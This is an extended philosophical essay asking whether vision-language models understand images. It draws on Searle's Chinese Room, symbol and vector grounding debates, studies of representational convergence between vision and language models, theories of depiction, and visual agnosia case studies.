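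*Are MLMs Trapped in the Visual Room?* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adapts Searle's thought experiment to images. In its Visual Room, people pass an image into a sealed room, where an operator "with no understanding of visual semantics" follows rules for recording its objects, facial expressions and layout and turns them into a description. We have to take the operator's lack of understanding on trust. Most of Searle's English-speaking readers can easily imagine not knowing Chinese, because they don't know it. It is much harder to imagine looking at a smiling face with normal eyesight without recognising the smile. It is also hard to see how the operator could follow a rule about facial expressions if he can't recognise any.

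Some people with visual agnosia, a rare condition usually caused by brain damage, can copy a drawing and still not recognise what it shows. One of them might be a suitable operator, since he could look at the picture, follow the rules and understand no more than before. But most readers could not check this by imagining themselves in his place, which is how Searle's thought experiment is supposed to work.

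Giving the operator numbers is a better solution because the model receives only numbers. In 1980, Searle similarly imagined the operator receiving symbols from a television camera.

However, a clever operator could find out what is in the picture. He would first have to guess that the numbers were a picture and work out their order, but people have solved harder puzzles. He could then mix red, green and blue paint in the proportions that the numbers specify, colour in a sheet of squared paper, 224 squares by 224, and see a dog when he stepped back. At ten seconds a square, the colouring would take him less than six days, which is less time than he needs to convert a single patch.

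This does not refute the premise, which says only that he *could* run the program without understanding the picture. An operator who never paints anything is enough to make it true. The painting does not help strong AI either, because strong AI claims that he would understand the picture by running the program. No step of the program tells him to paint, and he recognises the dog by sight. Searle's original operator could also have studied a Chinese dictionary in his spare time, and nobody would have attributed what he learned to the program.

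A dictionary gives the operator new information, namely what the characters mean, but the paints tell him nothing new about the picture, because the dog's shape and colouring were already in the numbers. So missing information about the picture does not explain why he fails to understand. When he looks at the painting, he adds a visual system and a lifetime of experience with dogs. The painting does not favour either Searle or his critics. Searle could say that no program can supply what the operator adds. His critics could answer that the operator's brain also starts from signals that no single neuron recognises as a dog, and that an image encoder might be doing the same kind of work.

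### Are pixel values just symbols?

Some people may feel that the numbers in an image file are not symbols in the way that words are. The word "dog" looks like "dot" and nothing like "hound", so its shape is no guide to its meaning. In an image file, a higher number means more light, and raising a number slightly changes the picture slightly. The grid of numbers also keeps the layout of the scene, so the numbers for a dog's head are next to the numbers for its neck. Harnad's distinction between codes fixed by convention and codes fixed by physics also separates words from photographs, but it does not depend on layout.

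Words come from a limited list, but a patch of 588 numbers, each with 256 possible values, can take more forms than any rulebook could list. The program therefore has to calculate a response to each patch instead of looking one up the way the operator might look up a Chinese character.

Still, the numbers are symbols in the sense that matters to Searle, because the operator can tell numerals apart by shape alone. If somebody replaced the ten digits with invented signs and rewrote the multiplication tables to match, he would get the same results without knowing that he was doing arithmetic. The layout doesn't determine what the numbers represent either, since the same grid could record three measurements at each of 50,176 points on a metal plate.

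The program also makes less use of the layout than one might expect. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' design, the numbers added for each position initially contain no information about the patches' two-dimensional positions, and the network has to learn how the patches relate in space "from scratch". Within a patch, the program multiplies the 588 numbers by their weights and adds up the results, so their order does not matter as long as it is always the same. Suppose the patches, and the numbers inside each patch, were shuffled in the same fixed way for every image, both during training and afterwards. The network should learn equally well, but if the operator painted the shuffled numbers as colours, he would see only speckles.

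Many newer models supply the row and column of each patch, so shuffling the patches would affect them. But shuffling the numbers inside the patches would still make no difference in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

Even after shuffling, numbers from neighbouring pixels tend to rise and fall together, and a network can learn from this which parts of the image belong near one another. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found no significant improvement when they gave their network two-dimensional positions, which suggests that it was learning the layout for itself. So pixel values have a structure that words lack, but the operator can do all of the network's arithmetic without noticing that structure, so it gives him no more understanding of the picture.

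## Do images connect a model's words to the things they name?

The operator does not understand the Chinese characters he hands out, which mean "a brown dog is lying on a beach". The characters might still be about the dog in their own right, or they might be about it only because Chinese speakers read them that way. Which is true depends on grounding, which is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they stand for. A language model trained only on text seems to lack grounding because it has only words to work with. Training it on photographs seems like an obvious way to provide that connection.

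### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The symbol grounding problem*, asked how a system's symbols could have meanings that do not depend on the people who interpret them. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. A reader who looks up the word for "dog" finds more Chinese characters, and looking those up leads only to others. She can read the whole dictionary without connecting any word to the thing it names.

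Searle's operator only follows rules, while the person in Harnad's example is trying to learn what Chinese characters mean from a Chinese-only dictionary. She fails because the dictionary only relates words to other words. Harnad proposed connecting the names of some basic categories to what people perceive. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by seeing horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

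Harnad later estimated, in the blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), that a person who already understood a suitable set of about 1,000 words could learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions. But she has to understand those 1,000 directly, which for Harnad means being able to recognise and handle the things they name.

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), think this solution is incomplete because connecting a word to a sensory representation connects two things inside the same system. It doesn't explain what connects the sensory representation to horses. Harnad's answer would be the robot's sensors, but a vision-language model usually has none of its own. If its image tokens are not about anything, connecting words to them does not make the words about anything either.

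### The octopus and the Thai library

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English, but is very good at finding patterns in the signals, taps the cable. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when one of the castaways asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it knows nothing about coconuts or any other object on the islands.

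Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like this. In their version of the story, the octopus answers so well that the castaways may never notice the change. This makes the octopus more like Searle's operator, whose answers are perfect by stipulation. Its messages still seem to be about coconuts only for the castaways. But this is an intuition about a strange case, like the intuition that a hall full of men passing numbers cannot understand Chinese.

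Bender and Koller also described a less discussed version with pictures. Researchers train a model on English text and a very large collection of photographs, but nothing tells it which words go with which photographs. They then show it a picture and ask how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Bender and Koller thought it would have no way to answer. So even in 2020 they thought the model needed something to connect the photographs with the text, and captions are the most obvious candidate.

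In 2023 Bender published another thought experiment, *Thought Experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, on her blog. She asks readers to imagine being alone in the library, with unlimited time and nobody to talk to, and to say how they could learn to understand written Thai. They may use any book without illustrations or writing in another language. This rules out the illustrated encyclopedia that many people would look for first.

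By removing these books, Bender concedes that pictures would help. A reader who found a Thai word next to a picture of a dog would have a good idea of what the word meant, because she already knows what dogs are and can recognise one in a picture. The picture connects an unknown word to something familiar, much as an English translation would. A vision-language model starts training without that knowledge or ability. It has to learn from numbers what pictures of dogs have in common and which words go with them. Bender's concession therefore applies to people who can see, and it does not show that captioned photographs would give a model the meanings of its words.

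### What could make a state be about a dog?

Suppose a vision-language model has an internal pattern of numbers that appears when a photograph contains a dog and makes the word "dog" more likely in the answer. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what would make such a pattern *about* dogs, and these accounts lead to different conclusions about the captions.

Causal accounts of meaning start from the fact that effects carry information about their causes, as smoke does about fire. A photograph of a dog fits this account well, because light from the dog determined the numbers in the file, and those numbers produced the model's internal state. A caption is connected to the dog less directly. Somebody looked at the photograph, or remembered taking it, and typed words such as "a brown dog on a beach" or "best summer ever". A caption that includes the word "dog" connects the word to the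 photograph, which is connected to the dog.

Text has causal connections with dogs too, because people who have met dogs wrote much of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, thanks to a chain of other people's reports. They count a language model as one more link in such chains. In a footnote they allow that images might give a model more direct access to some properties, such as shapes, since a picture of a round thing contains something round and the word "round" does not. But people choose what to photograph, so images also reach the model through human beings. On a causal account, then, images connect a model to dogs by a shorter route than text does.

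However, every state has causes, so a purely causal account makes it too easy for a state to be about something. It also has trouble explaining mistakes. If photographs of wolves sometimes produce the same state as photographs of dogs, we could say that the state is about dogs and is wrong about the wolves, but we could equally say that it is about dogs-or-wolves and is never wrong.

Accounts based on function try to solve this by looking at why the state exists. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood kept their owners alive, and a heart that fails to pump is defective. In the same way, some cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges, because detecting edges helped animals survive. Some drawings make people see an edge where there is none. The cells respond anyway, and they are then misrepresenting the scene. On this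 kind of account, the model's state is about dogs if three conditions hold:

1. It carries information about dogs.
2. Training produced or preserved it because it carried that information.
3. The rest of the model uses it for that reason.

Training on captions might meet these conditions. CLIP is trained to match each photograph with its own caption, so a state that responded to dogs would have lowered the penalty for photographs with "dog" in the caption. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this is enough because, they say, CLIP's training sets no standard of success beyond the matching itself. If people had captioned all wolves as dogs, training would have rewarded a state that responded to both.

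Coelho Mollo and Millière may be too strict here, given what they say about text. They argue that predicting text can sometimes produce states that track the world, because tracking a situation is a more efficient way to predict what people write about it than memorising all the sentences. The same reasoning should apply to captions. People mostly name things that are in the picture, so tracking its contents is an efficient way to predict the caption. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim about text to narrow areas with strict rules, such as board games, and web captions are messier than that. Still, naming an object in a photograph is among the more regular things people do with words.

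Finally, some philosophers hold that a word or mental state gets its meaning from its connections to other words or states. "Bachelor", for example, gets its meaning from its connections with "unmarried" and "male". On this view, a state is about dogs because it leads to conclusions such as "it is an animal" and "it may bark", and rules out "it is a cat". A text-only model can learn many of these connections, and captioned photographs add new ones between the word "dog" and certain shapes and textures.

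Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this account only for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. They think it leaves "dog" defined only by other words, as in the Chinese dictionary. Searle's example of a bored operator who reads his characters as chess moves shows that the same relations among symbols can fit more than one subject. Supporters of the account can extend a state's role to include what causes it and what the system does as a result. Photographs would then matter a great deal, but mainly for the reason a causal account already gives.

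Searle would reject all these accounts, since for him a state with original intentionality must at least be capable of becoming conscious. He would also dislike that thermostats seem to meet the conditions of the functional account, since engineers tune them until their readings keep the room at the right temperature. A supporter can accept this and say that it takes little for a state to be about something. A model's state could then more easily be about dogs, but this would matter less for deciding whether the model understands anything.

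### The vector grounding problem

Harnad's problem was about symbols with arbitrary shapes, while neural networks work with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how these lists could refer to anything without people to interpret them, and they call this the vector grounding problem. They first posted their paper in April 2023, and the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* published the final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in February 2026.

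Their solution combines the causal and functional accounts. For the functional part, they rely mainly on a late stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text. In this stage, developers usually collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train the model to make the preferred answer more likely. If people prefer true answers, training preserves the states that help the model give them because of how those states relate to the facts. These states then have the function of carrying information about the world, even though the model received only text.

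They argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can be enough by itself. Their best evidence comes from the network trained on lists of moves in the game Othello. When researchers changed its internal record of a square from "yours" to "mine", its predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. So the network was using the record, as the functional account requires.

From this they conclude that image input is neither necessary for reference, since a text-only model can meet both conditions, nor sufficient, since a model can take in pixels without having the right history. They also say that a vision-language model such as LLaVA inherits whatever reference its language model already had, and that the table of weights connecting the image encoder to the language model adds none.

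The claim about sufficiency is correct, but it matters less than it seems to because it holds only for image input without suitable training. In LLaVA, the last stage of training used questions and answers about images to adjust the language model's own weights as well as the connecting table. In models without a separate encoder, the language model learns to process images itself. Developers can also train a model on people's choices between answers about pictures. If training favours "there are two dogs" over "there are three" for a photograph of two dogs, it favours states that track the number of dogs in the photograph. That looks like the kind of history that Coelho Mollo and Millière's own standard requires.

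Coelho Mollo and Millière come closer to this position in a summary of the paper for the Brains blog. They write that the most interesting models have changed since 2023. Models that control robots now learn from images, instructions and movements together, and training keeps some of a model's internal states because they help the robot succeed.

### Objections to their solution

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that the late stage of training makes only a marginal difference to what language models can do, so it would be odd if that stage determined whether they have intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's abilities are independent of its intentionality, since a simple animal can have states that are about its surroundings and a complex system can produce impressive results without such states.

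Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an even odder consequence. Suppose somebody sets a model's weights at random and happens to get exactly the weights of a fully trained model. The two models would do the same arithmetic and describe every photograph in the same words. On their view, the trained model's states refer to things and the randomly set model's states do not, because the randomly set model has no history. If they are right, investigators could not establish that a model's words are about what a picture shows by testing its descriptions and examining its insides, unless they also knew how it had acquired its weights. People who find this hard to believe have a reason to prefer an account based on role.

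It is also unclear whether using human judges' preferences makes training depend on the facts. The judges prefer what they *believe* to be true, so if they all share a mistaken belief, training rewards states that match the mistake. Wojciech Kryszak, who commented on the Brains summary, made a related point about automatic controllers. Engineers tune a controller until it does what they want, and in both cases a human decides what counts as success. Coelho Mollo and Millière can fairly reply that people usually prefer true answers *because* they are true. But this reply also applies to people who write captions, which makes Coelho Mollo and Millière's doubts about CLIP harder to defend.

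Harnad thought they had missed his point. In *Vector Grounding?* he accepts that a person can learn most words through other people's words, as Helen Keller did, but only after connecting enough words directly to things she can perceive and handle. He argues that a program that processes only words cannot make those direct connections, however much text it has processed. A vision-language model also processes images and can pick out apples in a photograph, but it still falls far short of a robot that would pass his Total Turing Test.

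*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* sets a different condition for meaning. It argues that a speaker's intentions must determine which meaning is correct, because the same words can express different things on different occasions, and that language models have no such intentions. One reason it gives for denying them these intentions is that models trained purely on text have no information about the things that words stand for. Images would weaken this reason, but they would not persuade someone who doubts that models have intentions at all.

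In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that only grounding that connects representations to things in the world matters here, but says the problem is still unsolved.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises an objection that bears more directly on Searle, asking what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that grounding does not establish understanding, though they regard it as perhaps one of the things understanding requires. A brain cell can represent an edge without understanding anything about edges. So even if captions do connect the word "dog" to dogs, Searle could accept this and still say that the model understands nothing.

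### Do text-only models need the pictures?

If images were the only way to learn how visible things relate to one another, a model trained only on text should organise its concepts quite differently from a model trained only on images. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 language models trained without images and 14 vision models trained without running text.

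For each concept, such as a kind of palm tree, the researchers averaged the lists of numbers that a vision model produced for many photographs of it. They also averaged the lists that a language model produced for the corresponding word in many Wikipedia sentences. This gave each concept a picture point and a word point. They used 70 percent of the concepts to work out how to rotate the picture points to line up with the word points, and tested the rotation on the remaining 30 percent. For each test concept, they rotated its picture point and checked which of 79,059 words were closest.

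The best pair of models put a correct word among the 100 closest for 64.1 percent of the test concepts, compared with about 0.15 percent for random guessing. Li and colleagues also tried matching pictures to words by the words' length and frequency, which succeeded for 0.6 percent. Larger language models did better, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

The match is real but coarse, and only about one picture concept in 20 was matched to exactly the right word. For photographs of a royal palm, the 100 closest words in one pair of models included "palm tree" and "coconut palm", but also "palazzo", "paladins" and "palmtop", which are similar only in spelling. Words with a single meaning matched much better than words with four or more, probably because averaging mixes the meanings together.

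The two kinds of model learned from less independent data than Li and colleagues claim when they reason that only the world could have made the models alike. Two of the three families of vision models had learned to sort photographs into categories with English names. The third, called MAE, had learned only to fill in missing parts of images, and it still succeeded for about 55 percent of concepts with the same language model. But even MAE's photographs came from ImageNet, a collection organised around a database of English nouns. Its creators decided which things deserved a category and which photographs were good examples. Some of the similarity may therefore reflect how people divide up the world.

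The result bears on Bender and Koller's thought experiment about unlabelled photographs, which Li and colleagues consider misleading. They found that a rotation worked out from as few as 297 pairs of pictures and words performed far better than chance, but Bender and Koller specified that the model had *no* information about which words go with which photographs. When Li and colleagues tried several methods that use no pairs, all of them failed unless they started from a rotation already close to the right one. These results suggest that a model would need far fewer labelled pictures than one might expect, because the arrangement of words already resembles the arrangement of pictures. Likewise, a few hundred illustrations might greatly help somebody in the Thai library who had already worked out how Thai words relate to one another.

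### How much similarity is there?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that as neural networks improve, their internal representations become more alike, even when some learn from text and others from images. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared model of reality, which they compared to the reality Plato imagined behind the shadows on a cave wall.

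Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in how researchers had measured similarity between models. First, some common measures give a score above zero even for lists of unrelated random numbers, and the score rises as the lists get longer relative to the number of examples. Larger models represent each example with a longer list, so they look more alike. Second, researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of another and reported the best match, which gives models with more layers more chances of a high score by luck.

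The researchers corrected for both faults by shuffling. They paired each picture with the wrong text, recalculated the best match between layers, and repeated this many times to see what scores chance produces. If s is the real score, c is the level that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and 1 is a perfect score, the corrected score is:

s<sub>corrected</sub> = max( (s − c) / (1 − c), 0 )

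A raw score of 0.50 shrinks to 0.17 if chance can easily produce 0.40, and to zero if chance can easily produce 0.50.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with accompanying text. They used global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of points in the two models, and local measures, which compare only nearest neighbours. For each picture, the local measures count how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model match the ten nearest neighbours of its text in the language model. About 1 percent would match by chance.

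After the correction, the rise in global similarity with model size mostly disappeared. The correlation between the main global score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. So better language models are more similar to vision models in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

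High correlations like these show that models agree more as their ability rises, but the agreement may still be weak. Huh and colleagues reported that their best pairs of models shared about 16 percent of neighbours, and left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison of global and local measures mixed up two differences, because the measures differed both in scale and in whether they required distances to match. The paper introduces a global measure that does not require distances to match. For each model, it finds the set of links that joins all the points with the smallest total length, then counts how many links the two models have in common. This agreement survived the correction and generally grew with model size. It weakened when the shared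 links also had to have similar lengths, both for neighbours and for the links joining the whole set. On this evidence, language and vision models agree on which things belong together, both locally and across the whole collection, but agree much less on how far apart they are.

### What images add

These results weaken the claim that images give a model something that text cannot. A language model can learn from text part of the arrangement that photographs would teach it, with dogs near wolves and far from hamburgers. If a state gets its meaning from its role among other states, text alone supplies some of that meaning, and images add more.

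Images do not establish that a model's words refer to anything. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) argues that similar structure in two sets of vectors is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A street plan that happens to fit a town its maker never visited is not a map of that town. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the word vectors also match vectors inside a vision model, rather than objects such as dogs. If the vision model's vectors refer to nothing, matching them does not help show that the words refer.

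Captioned photographs connect particular words to particular kinds of picture, which the shared arrangement alone does not do. The evidence from the 297 pairs suggests that a model may need only a few such connections before the rest of its vocabulary can be roughly matched to pictures. This fits Harnad's view that a limited number of words need direct grounding and the others can depend on them, though he would not count matching words to image files as direct grounding.

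Images can also connect a model to a particular object. A text-only model may have states that are about dogs in general, but it has no information about the dog in a photograph that a user has just taken unless somebody describes it. When a vision-language model receives the photograph, light from that dog has determined the model's input numbers. Its answer can therefore depend on that dog, which on a causal account allows the answer to be about it.

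An image connects a model's words to the things they name only if the model's answer depends on the image. Suppose a user shares a photograph and asks, "What is my dog doing on the beach?" The model replies that the dog is running, because that is what people usually write about dogs on beaches. If the dog happens to be running, the reply is correct, but the model did not use the photograph and would have given the same reply if the dog had been asleep.

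## What would it take to understand what a picture shows?

A model that guesses correctly that a dog is running has not understood the photograph. Even a description that does depend on the photograph leaves a further question, because "understanding what a picture shows" can mean several things. Suppose that Rosa photographs her brown dog, Biscuit, asleep on a beach beside a sign that reads "No dogs". She sends the picture to her sister without comment. Understanding it could mean that the sister does any of the following:

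1. She names the parts: a dog, a sign, some sand.
2. She recognises the scene: a dog is asleep on a beach where dogs may not go.
3. She knows that it is a picture of a dog and not a dog. She does not try to stroke it, and she knows that Biscuit may be awake by now.
4. She knows which individual it shows: Biscuit, and not some other brown dog.
5. She grasps the intended meaning: Rosa finds it funny that Biscuit is ignoring the sign.
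6. She has a conscious visual experience of brown fur against pale sand.

A stranger who found the photograph could name the parts and recognise the scene without knowing Biscuit or getting the joke. The description "A brown dog is asleep beside a sign on a beach" is therefore good evidence that the describer has grasped the depicted content, but little evidence of anything else on the list. Searle and his critics disagree about whether it is evidence of experience, and whether that matters.

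### How a photograph can be a picture of a dog

If a picture shows a dog only by giving somebody a certain kind of experience, a system without experience cannot fully grasp what the picture shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) describes several theories of how pictures represent things, which differ on whether this requires experience.

The oldest idea, which goes back to Plato, is that a picture resembles what it shows. Nelson Goodman objected in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance, unlike depiction, works in both directions. Biscuit resembles the photograph exactly as much as it resembles him, but he is not a picture of it. Two prints of the photograph also resemble each other more than either resembles a dog, but neither is a picture of the other.

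The philosopher John Hyman has a more careful version. Seen from an angle, a round coin has an oval outline, which Hyman calls its occlusion shape. He argues that each patch of a picture has the same shape as the outline of the thing it shows, seen from some viewpoint. This is geometry, so a system without experience could work it out. But Hyman thinks that whether the brown patch is a picture of a dog also depends on viewers' ability to recognise dogs by their shapes and colours, and that the maker's intention normally settles which individual a picture shows.

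Goodman's own theory is that pictures stand for things much as words do, because they belong to a system of symbols with its own conventions. Pictures differ from words mainly because small differences matter more in them. A letter "d" is the same letter in any typeface, but a slightly thicker line or darker patch can change what a drawing shows. Goodman also held that between any two pictures in such a system there is a third. Digital photographs don't fit this, since each pixel can take only a limited number of values, yet people count them as pictures.

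If Goodman is right, reading a picture is much like reading Chinese, and a system without experience could do it by following the conventions. Flint Schier, another philosopher of art, objected that somebody who can recognise a cat in a picture, and who knows what dogs look like, can recognise a dog in a picture without further lessons, whereas knowing that the French word *chat* means "cat" does not help anyone work out that *chien* means "dog". This does not prove that pictures work without conventions, because people can also read new examples of some conventional systems, such as guitar tablature, without further lessons. But it does explain why an operator who could see the photograph would recognise the dog without using the rulebook.

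Schier concluded that a picture of a dog is something that can trigger a viewer's ability to recognise dogs. Dominic Lopes developed this idea in 1996, arguing that pictures carry visual information, which viewers interpret with the same skills they use to recognise things in front of them. Schier took recognition to be a kind of experience, which would rule out a system without experience, but the philosophers Mohan Matthen and Michael Newall hold that recognition can happen without experience. If they are right, there is a good case that a model that reliably picks out dogs in photographs, and can then do the same with drawings, has the ability to recognise dogs.

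Richard Wollheim's is the only one of these theories on which a system without experience cannot, by definition, understand what a picture shows. He held that looking at a picture involves a special experience he called seeing-in, in which the viewer is aware of a marked surface and at the same time makes out something in it. People can also see landscapes in the stains on an old wall, but the stains are not a picture of a landscape, because nobody made them so that people would see one there.

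Such a system might still do some of what seeing-in makes possible. If Rosa's sister scratched the print, a model could report that the scratch crosses the dog's image and that the dog is unhurt. That would be evidence that the model distinguishes the picture from the dog, whether or not it experiences either.

### What Searle thought seeing requires

Searle set out his theory of perception in *Intentionality* (1983). He held that a belief, a desire or a visual experience has "conditions of satisfaction", meaning what has to be the case for it to succeed. The belief that it is raining, for example, succeeds if it is raining. His example of a visual experience is seeing a yellow station wagon. *Searle on the Intentional Content of Visual Experiences* (Jafarov, 2015) explains that this experience succeeds only if there is a yellow station wagon there *and* its being there is causing the experience.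 Someone who hallucinates a wagon has not seen one, even if there happens to be one in front of him.

Jafarov objects that people who reflect on what they see find only a wagon, with no claim about causes. On this view, being caused by its object helps distinguish seeing from remembering or wanting, but the experience does not present itself as caused. Either way, on Searle's theory, seeing requires a conscious experience with the right cause. When a vision-language model receives Rosa's photograph, its input may have something like the right cause, since light from Biscuit determined the numbers. But if the model has no experience for Biscuit to cause, then on Searle's theory it sees nothing.

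The theory is about seeing things themselves, so applying it to pictures takes another step. Rosa's sister has a phone in front of her, not a dog. Lopes, following the philosopher Kendall Walton, would say that she literally sees Biscuit through the photograph, as if through a window. Others would say that she sees only the photograph and recognises Biscuit in it. We cannot tell which view is right from Searle's conditions for seeing a station wagon.

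In the same book, Searle discussed blindsight, a condition in which people with certain kinds of brain damage correctly answer questions about objects they say they cannot see. Searle said that these patients "see" the objects only in a sense, because they lack the visual experiences that seeing requires. In *Is Perception Always Experiential?* (2007), a guest post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, the philosopher Joshua Rust found this puzzling. Searle had written that whether some beings perceive by sight without visual experiences is an empirical matter, and blindsight looks like evidence that some do. A reader replied that the patients only guess when prompted, which falls far short of seeing.

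Rust then asked readers to imagine a patient who has no visual experience but whose guesses are as reliable as an ordinary person's sight. It is hard to say what else this patient would lack. Someone who thinks vision-language models have no experiences could describe them in much the same way. For Searle, the lack of experience is enough to show that neither the patient nor the model sees. Real cases of blindsight make it plausible that visual information can produce correct answers without visual experience, though only for much simpler tasks than describing a photograph.

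In *Seeing Things as They Are* (2015), Searle distinguished the subjective visual field, which he located in the head, from the objects and events that a person can see. When people close their eyes, the scene stays as it was, but their conscious visual field changes. He also argued that experiences get their content from what they are experiences *of*, and that to be red is, at least in part, to be able to cause a certain type of experience. If so, a model with no experiences could use the word "red" correctly and still not represent redness in the way people do.

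The Philosophers' Magazine's review of Searle's *Seeing Things as They Are* objects that if vision presents things only as causes of certain experiences, it doesn't show people what the things themselves are like. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that seeing can succeed or fail, because if there is no pea on the fork, nobody has seen one, even unsuccessfully. Searle can answer that the experience succeeds or fails, and that people see only when it succeeds. That answer seems adequate, but it assumes that seeing and hallucinating share a common kind of experience, which some philosophers of perception reject.

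### Patients who copy what they cannot recognise

People with visual agnosia have lost the ability to recognise things by sight, although their eyes work adequately and they still have their knowledge of those things. In associative visual agnosia, they can often copy a drawing accurately without recognising what it shows. Farah's *Visual Agnosia* (2004) quotes at length a case that the neurologists Alan Rubens and Frank Benson published in 1971. Their patient was a middle-aged man with brain damage from a sudden drop in blood pressure. His language and general mental abilities were normal, and his eyesight was fairly sharp, though he was blind in the right half of his visual field.

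The patient described a stethoscope as a long cord with something round at one end, and wondered whether it was a watch. He had to taste his food to find out what it was, but could identify objects at once by touch. He made excellent copies of line drawings but could not say what they showed, and he could sort drawings into groups, such as clothing and food, only if he could name them first. When he was told that an object was a pipe, he would say that he saw it now and could point out the stem and the bowl. If the examiner then suggested that it might not be a pipe, he was willing to believe that too.

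He described the stethoscope accurately, which showed that he could pick out parts without recognising the whole. He was confident about the pipe because of what he had heard. A model could similarly label the parts of a picture because the user had already said what was there in their question.

In 1968 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described this patient's kind of agnosia as a "normal percept stripped of its meaning", which would make the patient a real-life version of Searle's operator. Farah argues that the percept is not normal. Patients who produce good copies tend to draw slowly, line by line, stopping often to check. When she asked one patient on four occasions to name a picture of a baseball bat, he called it a paddle, a knife, a baster and a thermometer, all of which have a similar shape. If she is right, these patients, unlike the operator, don't see everything a normal viewer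 sees.

Farah also questions whether perceiving and knowing are separate stages. A conventional computer can recognise an object by making a description of it and searching its memory for a match. A neural network does not need a stored description to match, because the connections that hold what it has learned also produce the pattern of activity that amounts to recognising the object. If brains work like this, there may be no point at which someone has fully perceived Biscuit but does not yet know that he is a dog.

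*Intact Visual Imagery and Impaired Visual Perception in a Patient* (Behrmann, Moscovitch and Winocur, 1994) describes C.K., a 33-year-old man who had agnosia after a car accident. He named only 16 of 23 real objects by sight but all 23 by touch. He named 18 of 60 line drawings, while people of his age and education averaged nearly 57. He called a dart a feather duster, and asparagus "a rose twig with thorns". He copied ten arrangements of geometric shapes without a mistake, but piece by piece. Yet he identified the famous people in all 17 photographs he was shown, including unusual shots of Boris Yeltsin and the Queen.

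C.K. could therefore often tell *who* was in a picture even when he could not tell what an object in it was. An architect known as DS, the subject of *Persistent task-specific impairment of holistic face processing in acquired prosopagnosia*, had the opposite problem after a stroke. He recognised objects normally but could not recognise the Queen without her crown or Winston Churchill without his bow tie. Knowing what kind of thing a picture shows and knowing which individual it shows are separate abilities, at least for faces, since a person can lose either and keep the other.

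Brain damage can also make it harder to recognise pictures of things than the things themselves. *Visual Agnosia for Line Drawings and Silhouettes* (Hiraoka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2009) describes a woman who, after a stroke, recognised real objects and photographs but not line drawings, which she could copy precisely. *Static Visual Agnosia Following Awake Resection of a Left Frontal Low-Grade Glioma* describes another woman, who could not recognise photographs of her own family after surgery for a brain tumour but did much better with films and with real objects that somebody moved in front of her. Holler, Behrmann and Snow (2019) cite earlier studies in which patients with agnosia did strikingly better with solid objects than with pictures.

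These cases are awkward for Lopes, who holds that the ability to work out what pictures show goes together with the ability to recognise the things themselves. He could reply that a drawing supplies less information than an object, so a person with damaged skills may have trouble with drawings first. He also thinks that each style of picture needs its own skills, which fits a patient who can recognise things in photographs but not in line drawings. Either way, a model that succeeds with pictures might not recognise the same things through a robot's camera.

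Rubens and Benson's patient had visual experiences when he looked at the stethoscope, but he did not recognise it. So experience is not enough for understanding what a picture shows, even if Searle is right that it is necessary.

### What an accurate description proves

Suppose a model receives Rosa's photograph and outputs, "A brown dog is asleep beside a 'No dogs' sign on a beach." How strongly this supports the claim that the model understands the photograph depends on what understanding is.

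On an **ability-based account**, understanding the picture means being able to do what people who understand it can do. The description shows one of those abilities, and further questions can test others, such as whether the scene would still be funny without the sign or whether the dog is likely to notice a passing gull. A model that does well on enough such questions understands the picture, according to this account. Searle's objection is that the operator in the Chinese Room has all these abilities by stipulation and understands nothing.

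*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers a more demanding version, in which understanding depends on how far a system generalises instead of memorising. Someone outside the Chinese Room could ask for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. No rulebook could list every answer, so it would need a method that works for numbers not written in it. By this standard, an accurate description of one photograph proves little, because the model may have been trained on a very similar one. Accurate descriptions of many unusual photographs would prove much more. Searle would still say that a method for adding is just a better program.

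On a **functional account**, understanding also depends on how the model produced the description. One system might have an internal state that represents Biscuit as asleep and use it to answer other questions, such as whether he is likely to hear his name. Another might find the most similar photograph in a large collection and copy its caption. Both could produce the same sentence, but only the first has a state that plays something like the role of a person's belief. For a functionalist, the description is therefore evidence of understanding, but conclusive evidence would have to come from inside the model.

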